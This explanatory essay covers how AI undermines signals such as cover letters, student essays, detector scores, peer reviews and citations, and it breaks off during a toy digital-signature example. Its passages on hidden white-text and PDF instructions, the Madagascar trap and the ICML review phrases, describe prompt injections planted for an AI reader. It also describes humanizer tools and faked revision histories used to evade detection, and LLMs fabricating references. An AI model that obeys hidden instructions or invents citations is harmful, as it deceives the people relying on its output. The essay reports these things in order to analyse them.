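Employers with too many applications may use AI to sort them, but this can introduce a new bias. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), AI models wrote cover letters from candidates' CVs, all signed "Alexis" to hide the applicant's gender. AI evaluators preferred the letters from certain models regardless of the candidate's quality, so an employer could end up choosing applicants based on which model they used.

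A supervised test is a better replacement for the letter, because the employer watches the applicant do the work. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations and perhaps live tests, especially for more valuable jobs. They are hard to use for small jobs because they take so much time. Employers on Freelancer.com seriously considered about 17 applicants per job after ChatGPT came out. Testing each for 20 minutes would take nearly six hours, for a job that pays about $108.

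Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of the job before offering the rest. On a $108 job, the employer risks about $11. This works badly for a permanent post, because people who already have a job can't easily leave it for a week's trial, and people with children or a second job may struggle to attend a long test.

In Vaccari's model, requiring employers to offer more supervised testing can, under some conditions, leave them knowing less about applicants, because a dominant AI company may respond by designing and pricing its product for weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. AI companies may therefore adapt when employers change their checks.

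Meeting applicants in person stops them from using altered faces and makes it much harder for them to work secretly from another country. It also excludes people who live far away, can't afford the journey or have a disability that makes travel difficult, including some who applied mainly because the job was remote. An employer can exclude fewer people by meeting only the person it intends to hire and paying for the trip.

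Whether the trip is worth paying for depends on how many chosen candidates are fake. In Prince's case, more than 64 companies spent over $1 million in total checking and repairing their systems, or roughly $16,000 each. If a trip costs $400 and always exposes a fake employee, it pays for itself when at least one chosen candidate in 40 is fake. Few employers are likely to face a rate that high. But a company that holds defence secrets could lose far more than $16,000, as one of the Wangs' victims discovered when a worker got into files that the US restricts for military reasons.

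Payroll records can confirm past jobs without relying on a manager's voice. They need to come from the former employer or its payroll company, since an applicant can forge a payslip. Even genuine records may describe the wrong person. US tax and social security records listed most of the pay in Knoot's scheme under the name of the real Andrew M., so anyone who later checked them would see programming jobs that he had not done. Payroll records also miss people who worked informally, cared for relatives or spent their careers in another country.

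On Freelancer.com, employers have turned to reputation, a record of past work that the site itself keeps. This is hard on newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued workers with a high reputation about $87 more than workers who had never had a job on the site. Newcomers used to be able to make up part of that difference with a well-tailored proposal.

When existing staff refer an applicant, a named person again risks their reputation, and the employer already knows that person's voice and can ask them about the applicant again in six months. But staff tend to know people like themselves, so an office that relies on referrals will keep hiring from the same universities, neighbourhoods and former companies. Cowgill and colleagues also worry that employers who lose one source of information may rely on applicants' demographic characteristics instead. This apparently happened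 in the United States after some laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring.

A 22-year-old looking for a first job has no payroll record, few contacts and no former manager to call. An employer may have little evidence except a test and a degree, and the degree is only as reliable as the university's checks on who did the work.

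## Student essays

An employer who relies on a degree trusts the university's marking, and many of those marks are for essays that students wrote unsupervised. Universities treated a good essay as evidence that the student had read the material, thought about it and worked out how to explain it. Students could always cheat by paying an essay mill, a business that writes coursework to order. But that cost money, the essay might be bad, and somebody else then knew what the student had done, so most students found it easier to write the essay themselves.

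An LLM is usually free, writes an essay in seconds and will revise it as often as the student likes, and nobody else has to know. It can also do a small part of the work, such as one awkward paragraph, that hardly anyone would have paid another person to do.

### The Reading experiment

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in England tested whether their own colleagues would notice exam scripts written by AI (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They submitted 63 AI-written scripts under the names of 33 invented students in five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students.

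These were take-home exams, so the students had much less time than for a term essay. Some exams required four short answers within two and a half hours, and others a 1,500-word essay within eight. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers only removed reference lists and formatted the essays. The markers didn't know about the experiment. They had guidance on signs of misconduct, such as answers that seemed too good to be true, but no detection software.

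Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts and mentioned AI in only two of them, so 94% went undetected. The undetected scripts averaged just over five percentage points higher than real students' work, about half a degree class. Only 16% of the real scripts beat the typical AI script on the same module. The AI did worse than most students in the one final-year module, but that result comes from three scripts and a model that is now very old.

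Some of the real students may also have used AI, so the experiment doesn't establish how AI compares with unaided students. It does show that experienced markers passed work that no student had done.

### What students use AI for, and what they learn

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of the 1,054 UK undergraduates surveyed in December 2025 said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Much of this use was closer to tutoring than ghostwriting. Most students (61%) had asked AI to explain concepts, and 25% had generated text and edited it before using it. Only 12% had put AI text directly into their work, up from 8% in the previous survey and 3% in the one before.

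The survey asked what students had ever done, so it doesn't show that AI wrote 12% of essays. Some of these students may not have been cheating, since some courses allow this use of AI. In an American survey of more than 95,000 students in spring 2024, about two-thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9% of those users said they had cheated with it, according to the Miami Herald. People tend to under-report cheating, and AI use has grown since then.

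*College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating* (Stauffer, 2026), an article on a conservative American website, describes a professor who hid an instruction in a question, using white text invisible on the page, to include the word "Madagascar" in a way that made no sense. This exposed students who pasted the question into a chatbot and didn't read the answer. The method catches only the most careless cheats, and a blind student's screen reader might read the instruction aloud.

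Students who let AI do the work may also learn less. In *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself from the mast*, the economist David Deming describes a large randomised trial in a Turkish high school in 2023. Students practised maths problems with their books, with ordinary GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Both AI groups did better during practice. In the exam that followed, taken without AI, the ordinary GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the book group. The hint group did no better than the book group, though its students wrongly thought they had done much better.

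GPT-4 sometimes gave wrong answers, which may explain part of the harm. But the version with hints had the correct solutions and still didn't raise exam marks, so a more accurate model might not help much either. Deming mentions a newer study in which AI helped long-run learning when students had to submit their own attempt first.

### How text detectors work

Detection software looks for statistical differences between human and machine writing. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. The model gives each possible next word a probability based on the words before it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n words that the writer actually used, then

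perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text's perplexity is 2 if a language model assigns every word a probability of one half, and 20 if it assigns every word a probability of one in 20. LLMs tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but it can also mean that a person writes plainly or uses standard phrases.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with a measure of how much predictability varies across the text. Two others, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers, which learn the differences from large collections of human and AI writing. Each detector produces a score, and as with voice checks, a threshold that catches more fakes also produces more false accusations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution first decide what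 rate of false accusations it can accept, then set the threshold to stay below that rate.

A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage that a student copied. An AI detector has no original to show, according to guidance from CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre. A student who disputes the detector's score therefore has little concrete evidence to rebut.

### How accurate the current detectors are

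Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT and on passages written by three leading models. Each model read five passages by one author and wrote a new one in the same style, then wrote another on the same topic from a simple request.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
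| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

These results are much better than detectors used to get, and a university that dismisses all detectors as useless is out of date. But a student can give a chatbot five old essays to imitate, and the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of such imitations in scientific writing.

The human passages also came from well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates below 3% for the same three companies' detectors in 2025, but they used texts such as news, reviews and CVs. Students may write differently from all of these people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closer to coursework and also reports very few false positives when GPTZero or Pangram labelled a whole essay "AI". Both can also label an essay "mixed",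 and when the researchers counted that label as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

Universities have trouble detecting AI-written essays because students often use AI for only part of the work. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested a new detector on human drafts that AI had edited. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unedited human drafts, the detector caught 79% of fully AI-written texts. Editing made the human drafts look more like AI writing, so flagging only 5% of them required a stricter threshold. The detector then caught 69% of fully AI-written texts when the human drafts were lightly edited, and 52% with the heaviest editing tested. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot tidied up may therefore look much like one the chatbot wrote entirely.

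Editing can also hide AI text from detectors. In an older study summarised by Fortune (2026), 14 detectors missed about 20% of unedited AI texts, 52% of those edited by hand and 71% of those paraphrased by software. Current detectors may do better. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram held up well against a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, but GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable.

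### What a flag proves

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. The university's detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The detector therefore flags 90 AI essays and 18 human-written ones, so one accusation in six is false.

Now suppose AI wrote only ten of the essays. The same detector catches nine and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 990.

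| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | True accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | about 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | 4 or 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | about 5 | 35% |

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. In the second row, a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the flag alone can't meet even that standard. The university also doesn't know which row applies to it, because it doesn't know how many of its students cheat.

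Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, but that doesn't rule out a small false positive rate. Even if the passages were independent, a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would wrongly flag none of them about one time in 20.

The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 30 essays to a detector with a 2% false positive rate would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style doesn't change much between essays, so some students will be flagged repeatedly while others never are. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes an autistic student whom the same software flagged twice and the university cleared both times.

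### Students writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and hardly any of the American ones.

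The likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words, which lowers the text's perplexity, meaning it is easier to predict. A later account of the research, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that when ChatGPT made the TOEFL vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays. Students who wrote their own essays could therefore lower their risk of being falsely accused by having ChatGPT revise the vocabulary.

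The two groups differed in more than their first language, including age and essay topic. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers with versions of the same documents that native speakers had edited. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, the editing should have reduced false positives. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT.

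The 13 detectors' false positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from almost zero to 100%, so a university needs to ask about the product it uses rather than assume that all AI detectors are biased against non-native writers. Park and colleagues tested only publicly available detectors, not the commercial ones in Epoch AI's test, and one of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The 61% figure is for software from 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of a detector in 2026. But a low average error rate for professional writers doesn't prove that a detector is fair to foreign students.

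Universities have made things worse by handling flags badly. Aformeziem describes four cases published in July 2025 by the student ombudsman for England and Wales, which decided three of them at least partly in the student's favour. One student told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI. Another didn't see the evidence before the hearing.

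The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using the AI detector from the plagiarism-software company Turnitin in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did the same in January 2026. Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that other universities are setting scores above which a student may face discipline. A high score is a reasonable cause to talk with the student but a poor basis for a penalty.

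### Records of drafts

Some students now try to prove their innocence in advance. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) reports that students have recorded their screens for hours while doing homework. A word processor's version history is a less intrusive option, and shows whether an essay was written over a week or pasted in all at once.

Draft records used to be convincing because faking them was too much trouble. Tiku's *These teachers fight AI cheating* describes tools whose makers claim they can fool revision trackers by slowly typing AI text into a document. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that Grammarly, a writing assistant, offers a tool for examining version histories and also generates and "humanises" text. A student can also copy out a chatbot's essay by hand. Drafts can help an honest student answer an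 accusation, but a university that required them from everyone would create another check that is easy to fake.

### Supervised writing and oral exams

According to Kentucky's guidance, direct observation is the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI. Universities know how to do this, because they supervised most exams until the pandemic. They kept take-home exams afterwards partly because these were cheaper to run and easier for students with health problems or caring duties. Fortune (2025) reported that some lecturers were dropping take-home exams, returning to pen and paper, or having students do their homework in class.

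Costs differ widely between assessment methods. If an invigilator earning £15 an hour watches 40 students write for two hours, that costs 75p per student, plus the room and the usual marking. A 20-minute oral exam with a lecturer whose time costs £45 an hour costs £15 per student. For a module of 200 students, oral exams take about 67 hours of staff time, and a second examiner would double that. These wages are invented, but they show why a university short of money might prefer a detector. Aformeziem, who favours oral exams and staged submissions, accepts that every credible alternative to the take-home essay needs more staff time per student.

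Supervised essays are cheaper than oral exams but test less. They reward memory and fast handwriting, and nobody can read ten papers and change their mind about them in two hours. An oral exam held after a long essay can test whether the student understands it, because the examiner can ask why the student rejected a particular argument. The exam can't prove that the student wrote every sentence, but understanding matters more in most courses.

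Oral exams are unfair in their own way. The Reading markers didn't know whose work they were grading, whereas an oral examiner sees and hears the student. Students who are nervous or speaking a second language may do badly, and they include many of the people whom detectors wrongly accuse.

A university could save money by giving oral exams to a random sample of students. Examining one in ten would take less than seven hours for the module of 200. A student who cheated on ten essays would have a 65% chance of being examined on at least one. This works best if the oral exam counts towards the mark, because a student who can't explain the essay then gets a low mark without the university having to prove misconduct.

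### Assignments that allow AI

Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some assessments without AI and others that expect students to use it. The second kind avoids accusations of using AI and prepares students for jobs where they will have these tools. Lecturers still need a task that separates good students from bad ones, such as spotting errors in the AI's answer, and a better model may make that task trivial a few months later.

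The two kinds of assessment also measure different things. Deming describes an experiment in which Boston Consulting Group trained nearly a thousand consultants in data science tasks. Those with ChatGPT almost matched the firm's data scientists, but on questions they had to answer without it, they did no better than consultants who had never had it. An employer may be happy with work done with ChatGPT if the AI is always available, but would care about what people can do without it if it needed someone to notice when the AI was wrong.

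### What a degree signals

Employers value degrees partly for the skills students learn and partly, as in Spence's model, because studying is harder for some people than for others. If students can pass with almost no effort, a degree no longer distinguishes able and hardworking students from the rest.

How far this has gone depends on how much of the degree is assessed under supervision. Suppose a student submits AI-written coursework that gets 68%, an upper second on Reading's scale, and needs 60% overall for that class of degree. The student needs about 41% in the supervised exams if coursework counts for 70% of the marks, and about 57% if it counts for 30%. In the first case, the student can barely pass the work they did themselves and still get the same class of degree as someone who earned 60% throughout.

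The philosopher Jimmy Licon is less worried. In *ChatGPT Attends University* (Minding the Campus, 2025), he argues that the signal will change and that using AI well, without getting caught where it is banned, could itself show adaptability and an ability to navigate institutions. A degree still shows that someone was admitted and met deadlines for several years. But the Reading researchers pasted in the questions and submitted the AI's answers, which takes no particular talent, and few employers want to select for skill at breaking rules unnoticed.

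Deming approaches the problem from the student's side. He describes his classroom as a place where "we tie ourselves to the mast together" to get through the hard parts of learning. The phrase refers to Homer's story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Deming compares this with a savings account in the Philippines that stopped customers from withdrawing their own money, a restriction many of them wanted and benefited from. Students could do the same by agreeing not to use AI for their assessments.

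The agreement could help students learn even if nobody outside the class knew about it, because a student who writes the essay gets the practice. It fails as a signal to employers, because a student who used AI for everything can make the same promise just as easily. The savings account worked because the bank controlled the money, whereas students can break this agreement. An honest student might even lose out by keeping it if classmates who broke it got higher marks.

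A university could do what the bank does by supervising enough of the work and reporting the marks for that work separately. The example student's transcript would then show 68% for coursework and 41% for exams, and an employer could ask about the difference.

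## Scientific papers and peer review

Journal editors and reviewers want to know whether a paper's claims are true, but they can rarely check directly because they don't repeat the experiment. They rely on the manuscript instead. Before generative AI, a manuscript that used the right statistical tests, cited the relevant earlier work and explained its results precisely had probably taken someone trained in the field months of work, since hardly anyone else could have written it. The results could still be wrong, and an editor might reject good research because its English was poor.

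### Output and prose after ChatGPT

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

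The researchers couldn't see who had used an LLM, so they estimated it from the abstracts. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts written before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. If a later abstract resembled the rewrites closely enough, they counted the paper as LLM-assisted. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs from the author's first such paper, then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no such papers.

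After researchers adopted LLMs, their output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference is what you would expect if LLMs mainly saved time on writing in English.

However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method could produce an increase even if LLMs had no effect. Suppose a researcher posts two papers a month on average, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. If the monthly totals follow a Poisson distribution, the month before the first flag averages only 1.4 papers, because it can't contain any flagged ones. Later months still average two, so output seems to rise by 43%.

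Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis, then reran it with a different detector or different dates, chosen so that the results couldn't reflect LLM use. They reported the increases on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows them converted to percentages.

| Papers flagged | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| By an LLM detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| For containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
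| At random | 35% |
| By an LLM detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

LLMs may still have increased output. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that their study couldn't establish cause and effect, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that the true effect is zero. But 36% and 60% aren't reliable estimates of how much LLMs raise scientists' productivity.

Their comment doesn't examine the study's other main finding, which matters more to editors. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading ease score:

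reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The researchers measured the complexity of writing with a score whose sign they reversed, so that longer words and sentences scored higher. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality for preprints posted since 2023. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. The same pattern appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where the researchers used reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

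Long words and sentences don't necessarily make writing good, and a single complexity score can hide opposite changes. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of 21.36 million abstracts, reports that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler. Reviewers may also have marked some papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, even if the science was sound. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found the reversal with other measures of style, including promotional language. An editor who still treats sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research is likely to pick the wrong papers.

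The study raises the concern that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt many of the people LLMs have helped. One benefit it found was that authors who adopted LLMs cited 11.9% more books, and their other references tended to be newer. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined changes in scientific writing, including vocabulary and the density of technical terms, and concluded that the overall effect on research was still limited.

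### New rules for authors

arXiv publishes papers without peer review, after volunteer moderators check that they are suitable. The moderators used to step in when someone submitted far more papers than a person could reasonably write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has made it unclear what that limit should be. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

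| Date | Change at arXiv |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author |
| May 2026 | Authors risk a one-year ban for submitting unchecked LLM output |
| October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month and have three active at once |

The rule announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) covers papers that summarise other research or argue for a position. An LLM can write such a paper without anyone doing an experiment. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reports that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, although moderators had let some in. It also reports that the change didn't affect ordinary research papers. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work,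 but some of that work moves to reviewers at journals and conferences, who also have too much to read.

According to Gault (2026), arXiv used to accept an academic email address from newcomers but now requires an endorser to vouch for them. Finding an endorser may be difficult for a capable researcher who doesn't know anyone already on arXiv.

The monthly cap is less targeted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up moderators' time. The cap limits them, but it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A laboratory with ten members could still submit 20 papers a month.

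In October, the cap's first month, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many submissions there would have been without the cap, but the record suggests that a lot of the demand comes from people submitting one or two papers each, or from teams that split submissions among their members.

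Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, the amount of science entering the record depends on how much time volunteers have. Someone using AI and automated laboratory equipment might honestly produce more than two papers a month, and rejected submissions count towards the limit. Dietterich answers that careful authors were already waiting days or weeks because moderators were busy with poor papers. A cap is easier to defend as a temporary measure, as arXiv describes it, than as a permanent judgement about how fast a scientist can work.

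Journals first responded to generative AI with rules about authorship and disclosure. In January 2023, both *Science* and *Nature* said that an LLM could not be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. *Science* also banned AI-written text, but later that year it allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it, although editors learn very little from disclosure when authors are willing to lie.

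In 2026, the position paper track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, required papers to be substantially human-written. The organisers used the detector Pangram to estimate how much of each paper contained AI text. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and demanded evidence that 123 more had followed the rule, according to NeurIPS. The evidence could be a version history that included a draft from before the author used AI, although software can now fake such a history.

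Pangram had flagged every section of 28.2% of the papers, up from 8.2% in 2025. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, had even half their text flagged. The organisers also ran Pangram on passages edited in ways their rule clearly allowed, and it flagged none of them, but they tested only ten short passages.

The organisers' main argument was that reviewers have to check LLM-written papers themselves, because they can't distinguish a paper whose author thought of every idea and verified every sentence from one whose author did neither. The organisers accepted that they might reject work by careful authors, because they thought AI-written position papers offered readers little benefit.

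### References to papers that don't exist

LLMs sometimes invent plausible references. An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, because nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. arXiv may ban authors for including one, or for leaving in notes from the LLM, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors who return after a ban may have to get papers through peer review before arXiv will accept them.

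*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references. One in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. The totals aren't comparable because the collections and methods differ, but both studies found a sharp increase.

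Peer review doesn't reliably catch AI-fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers published at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

Software can check references cheaply, but it makes mistakes. At ICLR 2026, it wrongly flagged some references whose titles had been translated into English. According to ICLR, at least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper, and the conference rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. Authors can run similar software before submitting, so the check will probably catch fewer invented references in future. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts warned arXiv's ban might be impossible to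 enforce at scale.

### Fabricated data and paper mills

A paper can have perfect references and describe an experiment that never happened. Fabrication is a separate problem from AI-written text, because a chemist can have an LLM write up a real experiment and a fraudster can write up invented results by hand. Typing false numbers into a spreadsheet has always been easy. The main deterrent was the risk to a scientist's career, especially if other laboratories tried to repeat the work.

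Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, often based on fabricated data, to researchers who need publications for a job or promotion. They existed long before ChatGPT. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, many of them published before ChatGPT came out. Some mills disguised copied text with software that swapped words for synonyms, which produced odd phrases that helped investigators find the papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". An LLM can reword the same text without leaving that clue.

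Repeated images were another clue. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported finding inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of 20,621 biomedical papers. At least half of those papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. An image generator can make a new picture of cells for every paper, so a search for duplicates won't catch the fakes. A journal can ask for the original microscope files, which are harder to fake than the finished picture.

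It is difficult to say how much mills now rely on generative AI. They still have to find customers and get the papers accepted.

### When AI writes the review

Editors also treat a reviewer's report as a sign of effort. A page of specific criticism used to show that an expert had read the paper closely. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and some conferences require authors who submit a paper to review others, so many have reason to hurry.

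In late 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews for ICLR 2026 that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for unusual analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference for AI text. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), Pangram responded by screening all 75,800 reviews and estimated that about 21% of them, or roughly 16,000, were written entirely by AI.

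That estimate comes from a company that sells AI detection. Still, a 1% false positive rate on human-written reviews would account for only about 600 of the 16,000 flagged reviews. A bigger uncertainty is how the reviewers used AI. Some may have read the paper and asked an LLM to turn their notes into prose, while others may have uploaded the paper and copied the answer.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It also ran two detectors on every review. When both classified a whole review as AI-written, ICLR told the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, and they considered this when judging the review's quality. This reduces the harm from false positives, but area chairs have to judge thousands of flagged reviews.

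Another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, avoided general text detectors. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned LLMs and one that allowed limited help. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026), the organisers then set a trap like the professor's "Madagascar" one by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

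The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. The conference removed these reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers. The organisers estimated a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging even one review, but reviewers who edited the LLM's text or knew about the trap could easily avoid detection. The penalty was severe enough to make reviewers take notice, but it also fell on co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote the reviews.

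AI can help reviewers without writing the review. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*. The system used several LLMs to check reviews for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on a particular AI model, the system pointed to the table with the results.

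Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% figure doesn't apply to all reviews. The process cost about 50 cents per review.

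Papers in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial showed that AI could make reviews clearer and more specific, but it didn't test whether reviewers got better at identifying sound research. Testing that would require knowing which papers were right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes check whether an argument is right without relying on its author or reviewers. They write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language for a proof checker such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from results it has already checked. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the argument sounds.

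Writing a proof that software can check used to take enormous effort. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a team that wrote a version proof checkers could verify, finishing in 2014.

AI has made this much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 35-year-old problem about waves. A Lean version was ready one day after the models found the proof, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November the company released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-sided shapes in high dimensions. Sophie Huiberts (2026)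 reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that this proof also passed Lean's checks. Mathematicians don't need to know how much human work, if any, went into these proofs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one in the paper. A mistaken definition can also describe objects that don't exist, and Lean will then accept a proof that they all have some remarkable property, because there are no counterexamples. Readers also need to check that nobody has added an unjustified axiom. These checks usually take much less reading than the proof, particularly when the definitions come from a widely used shared library. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is interesting, so readers have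 to judge that too.

Most sciences have no equivalent, because their claims depend on what happened in the world. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 patients. Software can check that the references exist and that the averages match the data, but the patients could still be invented. Repeating the trial would test the claim directly, but it would take another 200 patients and could cost as much as the original, so journals almost never ask for it before publication.

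## What can replace a check that has become cheap to fake

A proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it, but a bank has to know who sent a payment instruction. Banks used to rely on voices and handwritten signatures, which are now easy to copy. They can instead call the customer back on a known number, which tests who answers the phone. A digital signature offers stronger protection because it depends on a secret that the customer never has to reveal.

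### Proving who sent a message

Digital signatures use two linked numbers: a private key, which the sender keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see.

1. The customer's phone creates both keys, keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one.
2. To send an instruction, the phone first reduces it to a hash, a short number calculated from the whole message. Changing one character gives a completely different hash.
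3. The phone combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and sends it with the message.
4. The bank calculates the hash of the message it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a hash of 4, the phone calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The bank cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash.

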